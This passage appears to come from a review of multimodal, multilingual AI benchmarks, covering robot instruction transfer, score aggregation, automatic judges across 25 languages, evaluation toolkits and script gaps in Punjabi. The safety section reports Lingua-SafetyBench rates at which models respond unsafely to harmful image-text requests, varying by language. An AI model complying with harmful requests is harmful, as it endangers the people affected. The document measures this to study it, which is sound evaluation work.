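| Greek | 10.0 | 20.4, 66.6, 23.8 | 2.2 |
| Both | 96.4 | 48.6, 80.2, 55.2 | 4.4 |

The first row shows the result for a held-out combination of language and task. The base model had been exposed to Greek, and the robot training had taught it the tasks in English, but it had never been trained to follow instructions in Greek. It scored no better than chance, which is 10% with ten goals. Adding Greek instructions to the training helped a great deal, but the size of the gain was unpredictable. Greek scores for the model trained on both languages varied by 31.6 points between runs, while its English scores varied by one point. A researcher who checked only the English scores would have no reason to suspect that a single run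 was unreliable.

The wrong-instruction control exposed a test that did not measure language. On a group of tasks with only one goal per scene, a model trained on both languages succeeded 84.6% of the time with Greek instructions and 82.6% with wrong ones. The control also changes the size of the gap on a larger set of 90 tasks, where the model scored 62.5% in English, 27.4% in Greek and 20.5% with wrong instructions. Dividing the Greek score by the English one suggests that it kept 44% of its ability. After subtracting what it achieved with wrong instructions, the share is

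(27.4 − 20.5) / (62.5 − 20.5) = 16%.

Kirouane and colleagues also recorded what the robot did when it failed. In 82% of its failures with Greek instructions, it completed a different task, which never happened with English instructions. The robot could evidently carry out the movements but had picked the wrong goal. This analysis covers only one run.

Some of what the model had learned was specific to one translation system's Greek. When a different language model wrote the Greek instructions, scores on the Goal tasks fell by an average of 23.3 points, compared with 3.9 points when the English instructions were reworded. Training on seven Greek phrasings per task instead of one roughly halved the drop. Transfer can therefore look better than it is when the same system translates both the training and test data.

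The direct remedy is to train the robot on instructions in the new language. Dong and colleagues did this with Chinese, and OpenVLA-OFT's average rose from 51.7% to 86.8%. Chen and colleagues tried to avoid the need for it. They trained a model on the robot demonstrations together with 50,000 questions about photographs, translated into all four languages, and added a term to the loss:

1 − cos(Uᵀh, Uᵀh_en)

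This is the retrieval loss for a matching pair, applied to the model's representations of a translated question (h) and its English original (h_en). U picks out the 128 directions in which such representations vary most. The success rate, averaged over the four groups of LIBERO tasks, rose from 62.3% to 89.5% in French, from 56.5% to 85.5% in Russian and from 59.3% to 90.8% in Arabic. The English success rate stayed at 95.3%.

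If the robot instructions in training were all in English, the model passed a test on a held-out combination, because it had used French only to answer questions about pictures. The paper's main text mentions translating only those questions, but a sentence in the appendix can be read to mean that the training data also included translated robot instructions. In that case, the gain would partly come from practice on the tested instructions, as it did with Chinese.

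## Turning many cells into a score

A benchmark with three tasks, four modalities and three languages gives every system 36 scores, one for each combination, and few people choose between two systems by comparing all 36. Developers therefore publish summaries, such as an average, a measure of spread or an index. Depending on how they calculate it, a summary can suggest a finding that the individual scores don't support, or hide one that they do.

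### Averaging gains across tasks

Tasks with different measures can't go straight into one average. Median rank gets better as it falls, while F1 gets better as it rises. Researchers who compare multitask with single-task systems often use the average relative gain instead:

G = (1/T) · Σ dᵢ · (Mᵢ − Sᵢ) / Sᵢ

Here T is the number of results, Sᵢ is the single-task score, Mᵢ is the multitask score, and dᵢ is 1 if higher is better and −1 if lower is better. Armitage and colleagues did not calculate it for MLM, but their 2020 results make a good test case.

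| Result on MLM | Trained on one task | Trained on both | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the text for an image, median rank | 43.1 | 19.9 | +53.8% |
| Finding the image for a text, median rank | 32.5 | 11.9 | +63.4% |
| Locating a place from images, F1 | 0.16 | 0.15 | −6.3% |
| Locating a place from text, F1 | 0.59 | 0.58 | −1.7% |
| Average | | | +27.3% |

The average gain is 27%, although two of the four results got worse. On the European version of MLM, the same calculation gives a gain of 22%, even though the F1 for locating places from images fell from 0.28 to 0.25.

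The size of the gain also depends on the retrieval measure, even when the systems are the same. Armitage and colleagues report recall as well as median rank. The average gain is 58% with recall at 10 (how often the right match is in the top ten). It is 79% with recall at 1, mostly because the starting values are tiny (0.02 and 0.04).

The result also depends on the baseline. If the multitask system is the baseline, the single-task system is 70% worse on average, not 27% worse. Taking the geometric mean of the ratios removes this asymmetry, so the multitask system is 1.53 times as good as the single-task system with either baseline. But the geometric mean still doesn't show the two losses, so the four results need to appear next to it.

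### Measuring the spread between languages

The coefficient of variation, which Gao and colleagues used in PM4Bench, has a similar weakness. Because it divides the spread by the average, a model can improve its coefficient by raising its average while the spread stays the same. These are the results of two Qwen2.5-VL models from early 2025 on the exam questions:

| Model and form of the question | Average score | Coefficient of variation | Standard deviation in points |
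|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, separate text and pictures | 17.35 | 0.114 | 2.0 |
| 72B, separate text and pictures | 35.92 | 0.047 | 1.7 |
| 7B, one image | 15.96 | 0.206 | 3.3 |
| 72B, one image | 30.46 | 0.212 | 6.5 |

When the question is an image, the two models are about equally uneven by the coefficient, but the larger model's spread in points is twice as large. When the text is given separately, the larger model is far more even by the coefficient, but the two spreads differ by only 0.3 points.

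Points are the better unit for showing how many more questions a model gets wrong in Thai than in English. The coefficient suits comparisons between models at very different levels, but it counts correct guesses as skill. If guessing alone scored 10%, the 7B model would have only six points of skill in the image form, and dividing its spread by six gives 0.55. The same correction gives 0.32 for the 72B model. Neither measure identifies the weakest language, so a benchmark should also report that language and its score.

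### Calculating the interaction

Four scores are enough to calculate the interaction, the extra loss when language and modality change together. Take these invented ones:

| | Text | Image |
|---|---|---|
| English | 80 | 70 |
| Hindi | 72 | 50 |

Switching to images costs 10 points in English, and switching to Hindi costs 8 points with text. If the two losses simply added up, Hindi images would score 80 − 10 − 8 = 62. The general formula is

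I = HI − (HT + EI − ET),

where each pair of letters stands for a language (English or Hindi) and a form (text or image). Here I = 50 − 62 = −12, so 12 points of the loss appear only in the combined cell.

Another reasonable way to combine losses is to add log-odds, which statisticians often use, instead of points. The odds are the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones, and log-odds are their logarithm. Adding log-odds is the same as multiplying odds. The odds are 4 for English text (80 to 20), 2.33 for English images and 2.57 for Hindi text. Switching to images therefore multiplies the odds by 0.583, and switching to Hindi multiplies them by 0.643. Applying both gives odds of 4 × 0.583 × 0.643 = 1.5, or a score of 60%. The combined cell falls 10 points short of this prediction, compared with 12 when adding points.

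Whether gains are measured in points or in odds matters little in the middle of the range, but near the top it can reverse a finding. On OASIS, the benchmark of photographs from Arab countries, adding the photograph raised GPT-4.1's score from 82 to 98 in English and from 61 to 81 in Egyptian Arabic. The gain in points was larger in Egyptian Arabic (20 against 16), but the odds rose almost 11-fold in English and less than threefold in Egyptian Arabic. The photographs therefore narrowed the gap between the two languages in points but widened it in odds.

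Points are easier to explain, but adding point differences can predict impossible scores. If a model scores 95 on English text, 45 on English images and 40 on Hindi text, the predicted score for Hindi images is −10. An interaction is more convincing when it has the same sign on both scales.

### Allowing for chance

A score is also an estimate from a limited number of questions. If a model gets a share p of n questions right, the usual 95% margin of error is

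± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n).

Kaleidoscope has 126 questions in Nepali. For a model that scores 50%, the margin of error is about 9 points either way, so a Nepali score of 50 and a Hindi score of 56 could easily reflect the same ability. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 1,070 questions.

The interaction is harder to measure because it combines the errors of four scores. With 500 separate questions in each of the four invented cells, the 12-point interaction has a margin of error of about 8 points. Halving that margin takes about 2,000 questions per cell. Parallel items usually reduce the number needed, because a researcher can compare the four versions of each question, which largely cancels out differences in difficulty between questions.

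Chance also inflates measures of spread. PM4Bench has 1,730 exam questions per language. For a model scoring 40%, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 1.2 points between languages if its answers in different languages were independent. InternVL2.5-78B's spread with separate text was 1.4 points. The spread due to chance is probably lower than 1.2 points, because all the languages share the same questions, but ranking models by spreads this small is risky.

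An average over languages is more precise than the score for a single language. With 18 languages of 126 questions each, the margin of error would be about 2 points for the average and 9 for each language. Kaleidoscope counts each language equally, so one Nepali question affects the overall score as much as 15 Hindi ones. Pooling all the questions would remove that imbalance, but the languages with the most questions would dominate, and the score would measure how well a model does on a typical question rather than in a typical language on the list.

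### Automatic judges in 25 languages

All these calculations depend on the scores in the cells being right. When models write free-form answers, another model often grades them, as GPT-4o does in PM4Bench. If the judge is less accurate in Kazakh than in Italian, its errors will cause part of the measured gap between the two languages.

In *Lost in Translation*, Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2026) built MM-JudgeBench to test this. It has over 60,000 pairs of answers in 25 languages. The judge sees an image, a question if there is one, and two answers, and picks the better one. About half the items come from VL-RewardBench, an English benchmark for judges, and the rest from OpenCQA, a set of open questions about charts. Gemini 3 Pro translated them into the other 24 languages. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and Laskar and colleagues averaged the two results. If their program could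 not parse a response, they counted it as wrong.

The table shows some of the 22 judges, all from 2025, on the VL-RewardBench items. Guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | Average | Lowest language | Highest language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.3 | 80.6 (Bengali, Kazakh and Russian) | 82.5 (Dutch) |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 68.8 | 62.0 (Kazakh) | 70.5 (Italian) |
| InternVL-3.5-14B | 58.8 | 53.3 (Kazakh) | 62.0 (English) |
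| Gemma-3-27B | 45.0 | 40.1 (Kazakh) | 50.2 (English) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 40.8 | 35.8 (Arabic) | 42.8 (Indonesian) |

GPT-5 was almost equally accurate in every language. Several other judges did worse than guessing, and badly formatted responses don't explain it. Gemma-3-12B used the required format 99.84% of the time but scored only 42.0, so it must have picked the worse answer more often than the better one.

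A judge whose accuracy varies by language can make a system seem better in one language than in another when it is equally good in both. If system A's answer is better than system B's for 80% of questions in both Italian and Kazakh, a judge with accuracy a, whose mistakes favour neither system, will prefer A in 0.8a + 0.2(1 − a) of cases. With Qwen3-VL-32B as the judge, A would win 62.3% of the Italian comparisons and 57.2% of the Kazakh ones. With GPT-5, the figures would be 69.0% and 68.4%.

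Averaging a judge's accuracy over the two answer orders also hides position bias, the difference in accuracy when the same two answers swap places. For InternVL-3.5-4B, this bias averaged 38 points on these items, so its average accuracy of 54.8% corresponds to roughly 74% in one order and 36% in the other. The bias was larger outside English than in English, at 14.4 points versus 11.0 for the Qwen3-VL family, 10.0 versus 5.1 for Gemma-3 and 31.2 versus 15.8 for InternVL-3.5. A benchmark that shows its judge the answers in only one order would therefore add more error in other languages than in English.

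Some of the drop in Kazakh may come from the translations. When Laskar and colleagues used two weaker translators, Qwen3-VL-32B's average accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.4% with one and 58.1% with the other. The Qwen models kept the same ranking, and they conclude that the differences between languages reflect real judge behaviour. The stable ranking is good evidence about how the models compare, but weaker evidence about the size of the Kazakh gap. The only native-speaker check they describe is for Bengali, where the speaker rated none of 300 samples as bad.

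The chart items need more caution because OpenCQA has no reference preferences, so GPT-5 supplied them. In a check of 300 samples, at least two of three human evaluators agreed with GPT-5 on 93.5%. Accuracy on this half still measures agreement with GPT-5, so a judge that shared GPT-5's biases would score too high.

Even GPT-5 was poor at judging answers to general instructions about images, scoring 60.9%, compared with 87.7% on mathematical reasoning. Benchmarks most need a judge for open-ended answers, since a program can check most mathematical answers against a reference.

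A second benchmark of judges, PolyVis, covers hallucination, safety, knowledge and reasoning tasks in 12 languages. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge under Multilingual, Multimodal and Multi-domain Constraints*, which introduces it, reports that a judge's performance depends on the combination of task, language and model. If so, a designer can't correct a judge's scores with one adjustment per language.

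Designers can test an automatic judge before relying on it. In *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, Chung and Freienthal generated customer-support dialogues in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian with identical settings, then checked whether automatic scores ranked the models in the same order in each language. Because the settings are identical, a change in ranking between languages may mean the scoring is unstable.

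Another option is to replace the judge with a small model that always gives the same text the same score. Alam, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained such scorers on about 564,000 texts in 107 languages. GPT-4.1 wrote the training labels, so the scorers may have learned its biases. The human-rated test set covers six languages, and the method handles only text.

### How the prompt changes the score

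Scores can also vary when no judge is involved, because different evaluation programs give different instructions and read answers by different rules. *A Composable Evaluation System for Reproducible Omni-Modal Foundation Model Evaluation* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes OmniEvaluator, which connects three existing sets of evaluation tools with one of its own to cover text, images, video and audio. The researchers used it to run the same models through two popular toolkits, lmms-eval and VLMEvalKit, once with each toolkit's own instruction, such as to answer in a single word or phrase, and once with a general request to answer "in an appropriate format".

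The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a 2025 model. The verifier is a small language model that Lee and colleagues trained to check whether an answer means the same as the reference.

| Benchmark | Scored by | lmms-eval, own instruction | lmms-eval, general | VLMEvalKit, own instruction | VLMEvalKit, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE (is an object in the picture?) | Toolkit's rules | 88.4 | 0.0 | 87.6 | 86.4 |
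| | Verifier | 88.4 | 87.1 | 91.5 | 87.8 |
| OCRBench (reading text in images) | Toolkit's rules | 80.5 | 83.2 | 25.2 | 25.2 |
| | Verifier | 86.0 | 84.9 | 85.1 | 84.8 |
| MMStar (mixed visual questions) | Toolkit's rules | 62.7 | 47.9 | 62.1 | 61.1 |
| | Verifier | 61.5 | 48.0 | 62.3 | 61.5 |
| RealWorldQA (everyday scenes) | Toolkit's rules | 69.2 | 69.9 | 69.7 | 69.5 |
| | Verifier | 69.3 | 70.1 | 69.7 | 69.5 |

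On POPE, the general instruction reduced the score from 88.4 to zero in one toolkit because the model answered in sentences, such as "Yes, there is a snowboard in the image", and the toolkit accepted only the bare word. On OCRBench, the two toolkits differed by more than 50 points with either kind of instruction. The verifier removed both differences but not the drop on MMStar, probably because the model's answers themselves were worse under that prompt.

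A scoring fault can look like a gap between languages or modalities. If a model gives one-word answers in English, as instructed, but writes full sentences in Hindi, strict matching will score the Hindi answers near zero even when they are correct. Researchers can check for this by having people read a sample of the answers marked wrong in each language.

The verifier judged 85.0% of 1,566 human-checked test cases correctly, while Claude Opus 4.8, the best of the models tested, judged 90.4% correctly. The test set was deliberately weighted towards disputed answers. The verifier reads only the question, the reference and the answer, so it can't examine images or run programs.

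OmniEvaluator's dashboard also shows the average verifier score over all benchmarks as a guide for choosing between models. Lee and colleagues argue that this average is comparable across benchmarks because every verifier score runs from 0 to 100, but scores on the same scale don't necessarily mean the same thing. On MBPP, a set of programming problems, about half of each of three models' programs passed the tests, but the verifier accepted 76% to 87% of each model's programs. The model with the best test results had the lowest verifier score. On LibriSpeech, a speech recognition test, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B had a slightly lower word error rate than the 3B version (2.3% against 2.6%), but the verifier accepted fewer of its transcripts (63.5% against 71.2%). Lee and colleagues recommend using the verifier alongside each benchmark's own measure, and these results support that.

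### One index for five modalities

*Modality Maturity Index* (Patel, Hupkes and Strader, 2026) goes further towards a single number. Its 893 English prompts test whether a model can take in text, images, audio, video and documents and respond in the right form. The prompts usually imply the form without naming it. For example, a request to be talked through an omelette recipe implies audio.

For each prompt, human writers listed criteria for every form a good response should include. The index averages the criteria within each form, then averages over the forms, then over the prompts. A missing form scores zero. A separate measure, the Modality Presence Score, is the F1 between the forms the prompt calls for and those the model returned, regardless of their quality.

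One of their examples shows how much these rules matter. A user learning to crochet wants a video of patterns and finger movements, still images of the patterns, and the pronunciation of the word. The video has three criteria, the images one and the audio one. Suppose a model returns perfect images and audio but no video:

| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Average over the three forms (the index) | (0 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.67 |
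| Share of the five criteria met | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| Presence score (precision 1, recall 2/3) | 0.80 |
| All requested forms present | 0 |

In the main test, five models returned so few images, recordings and videos that Patel and colleagues published only the presence scores. GPT-5.4 scored highest at 34.9 and Claude Opus 4.6 lowest at 15.6. The models had no tools, so the scores don't reflect the products built around them.

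A prompt that a model can't accept as input counts as zero, so a low score can have several causes. Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't accept 37.0% of the prompts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro couldn't accept 8.0%. Dividing each score by the share of prompts the model accepted raises Claude from 15.6 to about 25 and Gemini from 25.4 to about 28. Most of the ten-point gap between them therefore comes from which files they can open, although the two models didn't accept the same prompts.

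To test the criteria themselves, Patel and colleagues gave three models tools for making images, audio and video, and had Gemini 3 Flash grade the results:

| Model with tools | Index | Index without documents | Text | Image | Audio | Video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

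The experiment gave no model a tool for making documents, so all three scored zero on them, which lowered every index by 6 to 12 points. Patel and colleagues warn against reading the run as a ranking. The judge and all the generating tools were Google models, which may have favoured Gemini.

The judge agreed with human annotators on 70.8% of 1,499 decisions. Since about half would agree by chance, Patel and colleagues also report Scott's π, which is the agreement beyond chance as a fraction of the maximum possible beyond chance. It was 0.41 overall, 0.34 for text, 0.28 for images, 0.31 for video and 0.45 for audio. The overall figure is higher than three of its four parts, probably because the judge and the people agreed that some of these forms were generally better than others. That agreement is weak evidence that the judge can tell a good image from a bad one.

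### Whether to publish a single score

The best argument for a single score is that it limits selective reporting. If two systems of equal ability are compared on 36 independent cells, the chance that at least one cell shows a difference at the usual 5% significance level is 84%. A developer who can choose the cell afterwards will usually have a difference to report. An average with weights fixed in advance prevents this, and it has a smaller margin of error than any one cell. It is also useful for tracking a model during training, when the tests, prompts and judge stay the same and only the model changes.

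The argument against a single score is that the ranking depends on the weights. In the experiment with tools, Claude Opus 4.8 had a higher index than GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4 did better on text. If documents are left out and images, audio and video get equal weight, GPT-5.4 ranks higher once text counts for more than about 62% of the total. Many people use these systems mainly for text, so the published order is wrong for them. The index also covers only English, so changing the weights can't show how the systems perform in other languages.

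A single score is therefore worth publishing if it comes with the cells, the number of questions in each, and the weights. Empty cells should be shown as empty, as they are on OmniEvaluator's dashboard, because counting them as zero lowers a system's score for tests that were never run, and leaving them out of the average raises its score when the missing tests are hard.

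## What single-modality and single-language benchmarks miss

Leaving a combination of task, modality and language out of a benchmark matters only if scores on the tested combinations are a poor guide to the missing one. A benchmark could omit image tasks in Swahili with little loss if a model's scores on image tasks in English and text tasks in Swahili reliably predicted its score on them. Several studies from 2024 to 2026 gave models the same questions under different conditions, so their results can be used to compare narrow tests with wider ones.

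### English picture questions in six Indian languages

*Cross-Lingual Gaps in Visual STEM Reasoning* (Swastik R, 2026) tested eight models from 2024 and 2025 on 980 questions with images from three English science and mathematics benchmarks (MathVista, ScienceQA and MMMU). Each model answered every question in English, Hindi, Bengali, Marathi, Tamil, Telugu and Kannada. The translation program IndicTrans2 translated the questions and answer options, while the images stayed the same.

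| Model | English | Average of six Indian languages | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 64.9 | 40.0 | 24.9 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 55.4 | 40.5 | 14.9 |
| GPT-4o | 54.5 | 43.2 | 11.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 51.8 | 42.0 | 9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.3 | 30.5 | 20.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 50.3 | 34.8 | 15.5 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 45.6 | 25.2 | 20.4 |
| Aya-Vision-8B | 42.0 | 20.2 | 21.9 |

Qwen3-VL-30B leads by more than nine points on the English questions but comes fourth in the Indian languages. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL scored no better than the 7-billion one in English, but 4.3 points higher in the Indian languages. That comparison is less reliable than it looks, because the scoring program could not find an answer in 21.3% of the larger model's English responses, against 6.6% of the smaller model's.

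The measured losses are probably too large. A language model checked 300 of the translations and found a major error or omission in 19%. The scoring was also faulty. For 114 MathVista questions, the answer key is the text of an option, and translation changed that text, sometimes only by adding a space to "6cm". For the five models that ran on commercial services, the scorer could mark answers correct on all 114 questions in English but on only 24 or 25 in each Indian language. This could account for up to 9.2 points of their loss, which is nearly all of Gemma's.

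ScienceQA and MMMU do not have this fault, and the models still differ widely on them. Qwen3-VL-30B lost 21.5 points on ScienceQA and 22.8 on MMMU, while Gemma gained 2.7 on ScienceQA and lost 5.4 on MMMU. So the change in ranking is more reliable than the size of any one loss.

A prompt that lowers a model's score only slightly in English can also lower it much more in other languages. When Swastik R told Qwen2.5-VL-7B to think step by step, its score fell by 1.8 points in English, 14.4 in Bengali and 11.4 in Kannada, and rose by 3.3 in Marathi. Much of the drop may be due to formatting, since unreadable answers became 13 to 17 points more common in the three languages with the largest losses.

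### Medical images in eight languages

Newer models lost less on medical questions. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Cross-Lingual Degradation in Multilingual Medical VQA*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) assembled 2,071 English questions about medical images, such as chest X-rays, and translated them into seven other languages. Google Translate made the drafts, GPT-5.4 corrected the terminology, and members of the research group with medical and linguistic training reviewed the result. On the two kinds of question they report figures for, GPT-5.4 changed between 36% and 84% of the drafts, depending on the language.

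The team tested five models on half of the questions. The table averages their published scores over four kinds of question, weighting each kind equally.

| Model | English | Average of seven other languages | Weakest language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.3 | 78.4 | 77.2 (French) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 71.6 | 69.1 | 67.7 (French) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.2 | 65.6 | 64.5 (Arabic) |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 62.2 | 55.1 | 49.7 (Arabic) |
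| Gemma 3 12B | 54.3 | 48.8 | 46.5 (Bulgarian) |

GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3.5-9B score almost the same in English but nearly six points apart in Arabic. GPT-5.4-mini may have had a slight advantage because a model from the same family edited the translations.

The effect of language also varied with the kind of question, which a test given only in English can't show. Models scored lowest, 55.8 on average, on questions that compare images of the same patient taken at different times, but their scores on these questions varied least between languages (5.2 points from best to worst). The range was 8.1 points for questions that combine an image with a written patient history, which contain more text to misread. It was also 8.1 points for questions about the location, size or severity of a finding, but the test has only 118 of those, so one question is worth almost a point.

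Some of the loss could be recovered without training. For each language, Wang and colleagues used the other half of the questions to measure how a model's internal representation of a question differs from its representation of the English original. They then added the average difference to the model's representations while it answered new questions. Across three open models, this raised scores outside English by 2.4 points on average and lowered none. The models evidently had some medical knowledge that they could use in English but failed to use in the other languages.

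### One language in three scripts

Even a benchmark that covers every language can miss differences between scripts, because some languages have more than one. Punjabi speakers write in Gurmukhi in India, in Shahmukhi (a form of the Perso-Arabic script) in Pakistan, and often in Latin letters online. *Not Truly Multilingual* (Singh, Pawar and colleagues, 2026) introduces PuMVR, a set of 1,000 multiple-choice questions about images, each written in all three scripts. Two paid annotators checked every item and agreed almost perfectly that the versions matched.

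The team tested ten models from 2024 and 2025 on 375 of the questions. The gap between a model's scores in its best and worst scripts ranged from 4.1 points for Qwen2-VL-72B to 16.3 for Llama-3.2-11B. Eight of the ten models did best in Gurmukhi, and scores averaged 7.7 points lower in Shahmukhi than in Gurmukhi. A benchmark that tests Punjabi only in Gurmukhi would overstate how well most of these models work for people in Pakistan.

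Singh and colleagues also report the share of questions that each model answers correctly in all three scripts. GPT-4o's share was 78.1%, although it scored 90.9% in Gurmukhi. The lowest share for any model was 24.8%. This measure reflects ability as well as consistency, because a model's share cannot exceed its score in its weakest script. Llama's share of 27.5% is low, but it could not have been higher than about 46%, the model's score in Shahmukhi.

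The team ran the questions without the images as well, which shows what a text-only test would have found:

| Model | Gap between scripts, text only | Gap between scripts, with images |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15.9 | 6.7 |
| GPT-4o | 11.7 | 4.3 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 12.2 | 16.3 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 2.4 | 11.1 |

The paper concludes that images help uniformly but do not close the gap. The gap did persist in all ten models, but images narrowed it in five and widened it in the other five, so the help was not uniform. This is partly because scores close to chance or to 100 leave little room for a gap. Without images, Kimi-VL scored between 35.7 and 38.1, not far above the 25 it would get by guessing, and with images, GPT-4o scored about 90. The text-only gap would have been a poor predictor of the gap with images.

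Solved examples in the prompt had an even less predictable effect. Three examples in Gurmukhi cut Qwen2-VL-72B's Gurmukhi score from 83.5 to 33.6, while three in Latin letters left its Latin-script score at 80.3. The team did not try other examples or wordings, so the effect could be specific to this prompt.

### Text and images in 205 languages

*MVL-SIB* (Schmidt, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) tested the same split between text and images on a much larger scale. It uses 1,004 sentences, each on one of seven topics such as health or sports, which professional translators had put into 205 language varieties. It also has ten images for each topic. In one task, a model reads one, three or five sentences on a topic and picks the matching image out of four. In the text-only version, it picks the name of the topic instead. All the models could name the topic of every image, so a wrong choice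 should not come from failing to recognise the picture.

The table compares English with the 51 varieties that have the smallest Wikipedias. Each cell gives the English score first.

| Model (2024) | Sentences given | Pick the topic's name | Pick the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 92.4 → 74.3 | 77.5 → 61.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 99.1 → 92.1 | 89.1 → 77.2 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 1 | 91.7 → 58.3 | 66.2 → 39.7 |
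| InternVL2.5-8B | 5 | 99.0 → 80.9 | 68.7 → 46.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 1 | 89.1 → 59.1 | 71.7 → 43.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 5 | 97.5 → 79.8 | 68.6 → 46.6 |

InternVL2.5-8B would have scored 80.9 on a multilingual text test in the poorest languages and 68.7 on an English image test. When the test combined images with those languages, it scored 46.2, where guessing gives 25. In some languages, including N'Ko and Tamazight, no model did better than guessing.

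Schmidt and colleagues conclude that models' performance declines faster with images than with text as languages become lower-resource. Their numbers support this only in part. With five sentences, all three models in the table lost four to five points more with images than with text, but with one sentence, all three lost more with text. When the drops are measured in odds instead of points, the text scores fell further in every row of the table, because they started so close to 100. The data are therefore weak evidence for an interaction between language and modality.

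These results are better evidence that two narrow tests can predict a model's score on a combination of language and modality when the test items match. Suppose a researcher has only InternVL's English scores and its text scores in the poorest languages. Its text score is 18.1 points lower in those languages than in English. Subtracting that gap from its English image score of 68.7 gives an estimated image score of 50.6 in those languages, which is 4.4 points above the real score. Across the six rows, this estimate is off by at most seven points. Scores from ordinary text and image benchmarks can't be combined this way because their questions differ.

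In a similar comparison in the Indian-language study, Swastik R removed the images for one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and the gap between English and the Indian languages fell from 20.8 points to 12.7. This drop is weak evidence that the model used images less when the question was in an Indian language, because without an image it replied to 26.2% of the English questions with a phrase such as "I cannot", which counted as wrong. When only readable answers are counted, the image added 7.3 points in English and 3.8 to 11.2 points in the Indian languages, so the apparent difference in image use mostly disappears.

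### Missing tasks and answers in the wrong language

A narrow set of tasks can also hide a weakness that exists in every language. *M5* (Schneider and Sitaram, 2024) tested 18 models available by March 2024 on five image-and-text tasks in 41 languages. In one new task, the model sees five photographs and a statement that is true of four, and has to find the exception. In one example, the statement is that all the pictures show soap and no people, but one picture includes a person. Native speakers of 12 languages, including Amharic, Berber, Hausa and Zulu, wrote about 120 statements each.

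Guessing scores 20% on the outlier task. GPT-4V scored 70% in English and 42% in the other languages, and Gemini Pro Vision scored 52% and 36%. None of the 16 open models exceeded 28% in English or 23% in the other languages. Many of these models looked competent on the older tasks. LLaVA 1.6 34B, for example, scored 87% in English at judging whether a statement was true of two photographs, but 26% on the outlier task. These are old models, and their scores are not evidence about current ones, but they show how a failure can go unnoticed when a set of benchmarks keeps repeating familiar tasks.

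The outlier task was too hard to measure a language gap in the open models. The 18 models averaged 22% both in English and in the other languages, so their equal scores are not evidence that they treat languages fairly.

An English test can't show whether a model will reply in another language when asked. Schneider and Sitaram asked models for image captions in eight languages and used a program to identify the language of each reply. The models used the requested language 99% of the time for English, but only 65% of the time for Russian and 67% for Japanese. BakLLaVA almost never wrote Chinese, Japanese, Russian or Turkish. The two small mBLIP models, whose training data covered 96 languages, replied in the right language almost every time.

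Benchmarks that translate only the questions miss much of a model's weakness in other languages, because a model can understand a Hindi question and be unable to answer it in Hindi. In xGQA, where the answers are always in English, the average score fell from 57% in English to 37% in the other languages. In MaXM, where the model must answer in the language of the question, it fell from 51% to 24%. The comparison is rough because the two datasets use different images and questions.

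A benchmark can also be narrow because its photographs all come from one region. M5's new photographs come from homes around the world, but the paper doesn't separate the effect of the pictures from that of the language. *DRISHTIKON* (2025), a benchmark about Indian culture, describes an earlier result from CulturalVQA, which covers 11 countries, in which GPT-4V and Gemini did better on North American questions than on African ones.

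### Safety gaps that change direction

*Lingua-SafetyBench* (Shi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models respond unsafely to harmful requests. It contains 100,440 image-text pairs in ten languages. The harmful meaning is mainly in the image in about half of the pairs and mainly in the text in the rest. GPT-5 judged the responses of 11 open models. The team compared English and Chinese, which it calls high-resource languages, with the other eight.

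| Where the harmful meaning lies | Unsafe responses, English and Chinese | Unsafe responses, other eight languages |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly in the image | 34.4% | 31.7% |
| Mainly in the text | 44.1% | 47.9% |
| All items | 39.3% | 40.0% |

Models were less safe in the other eight languages when the harm was in the text and safer when it was in the image, but these differences nearly cancel out in the overall rates. A researcher with only the text-led items would have wrongly predicted that models were also less safe in those languages on the image-led ones. Shi and colleagues think models were safer on the image-led items partly because they failed to understand the images. If so, better comprehension could make models less safe in those languages.

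The pattern is an average and does not hold for every model. Gemma 3 was safer in the other eight languages on both kinds of item, and Qwen3-VL was less safe on both. The differences are also small compared with the judge's errors. In a check of 3,840 responses, the judge, GPT-5, agreed with people 95.8% of the time in English and 91.4% in Finnish. English had the lowest overall rate of unsafe responses (37.5%) and Finnish the highest (44.0%), so some of the gap may come from the judge. The language groups are also odd, because Japanese counts as less-resourced here but is in the top class of the scale by Joshi and colleagues.

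From Qwen2-VL to Qwen2.5-VL to Qwen3-VL, the overall rate of unsafe responses fell from 53.8% to 46.5% to 31.3%, but the gap between the two language groups on text-led items grew from 2.5 points to 7.0 to 11.9. Tests in English and Chinese alone would have shown the overall improvement but missed the widening gap.

### What developers report and how large the gaps are now

Developers' lists of tests give little information about combinations of modality and language. In its report on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic names multimodal tasks and multilingual tests as separate areas, so readers can't tell whether any multimodal tests were in a language other than English or whether any multilingual tests had images. The audit of model releases by Uppadhyay and colleagues doesn't answer this question either, because it did not record which multilingual datasets had images.

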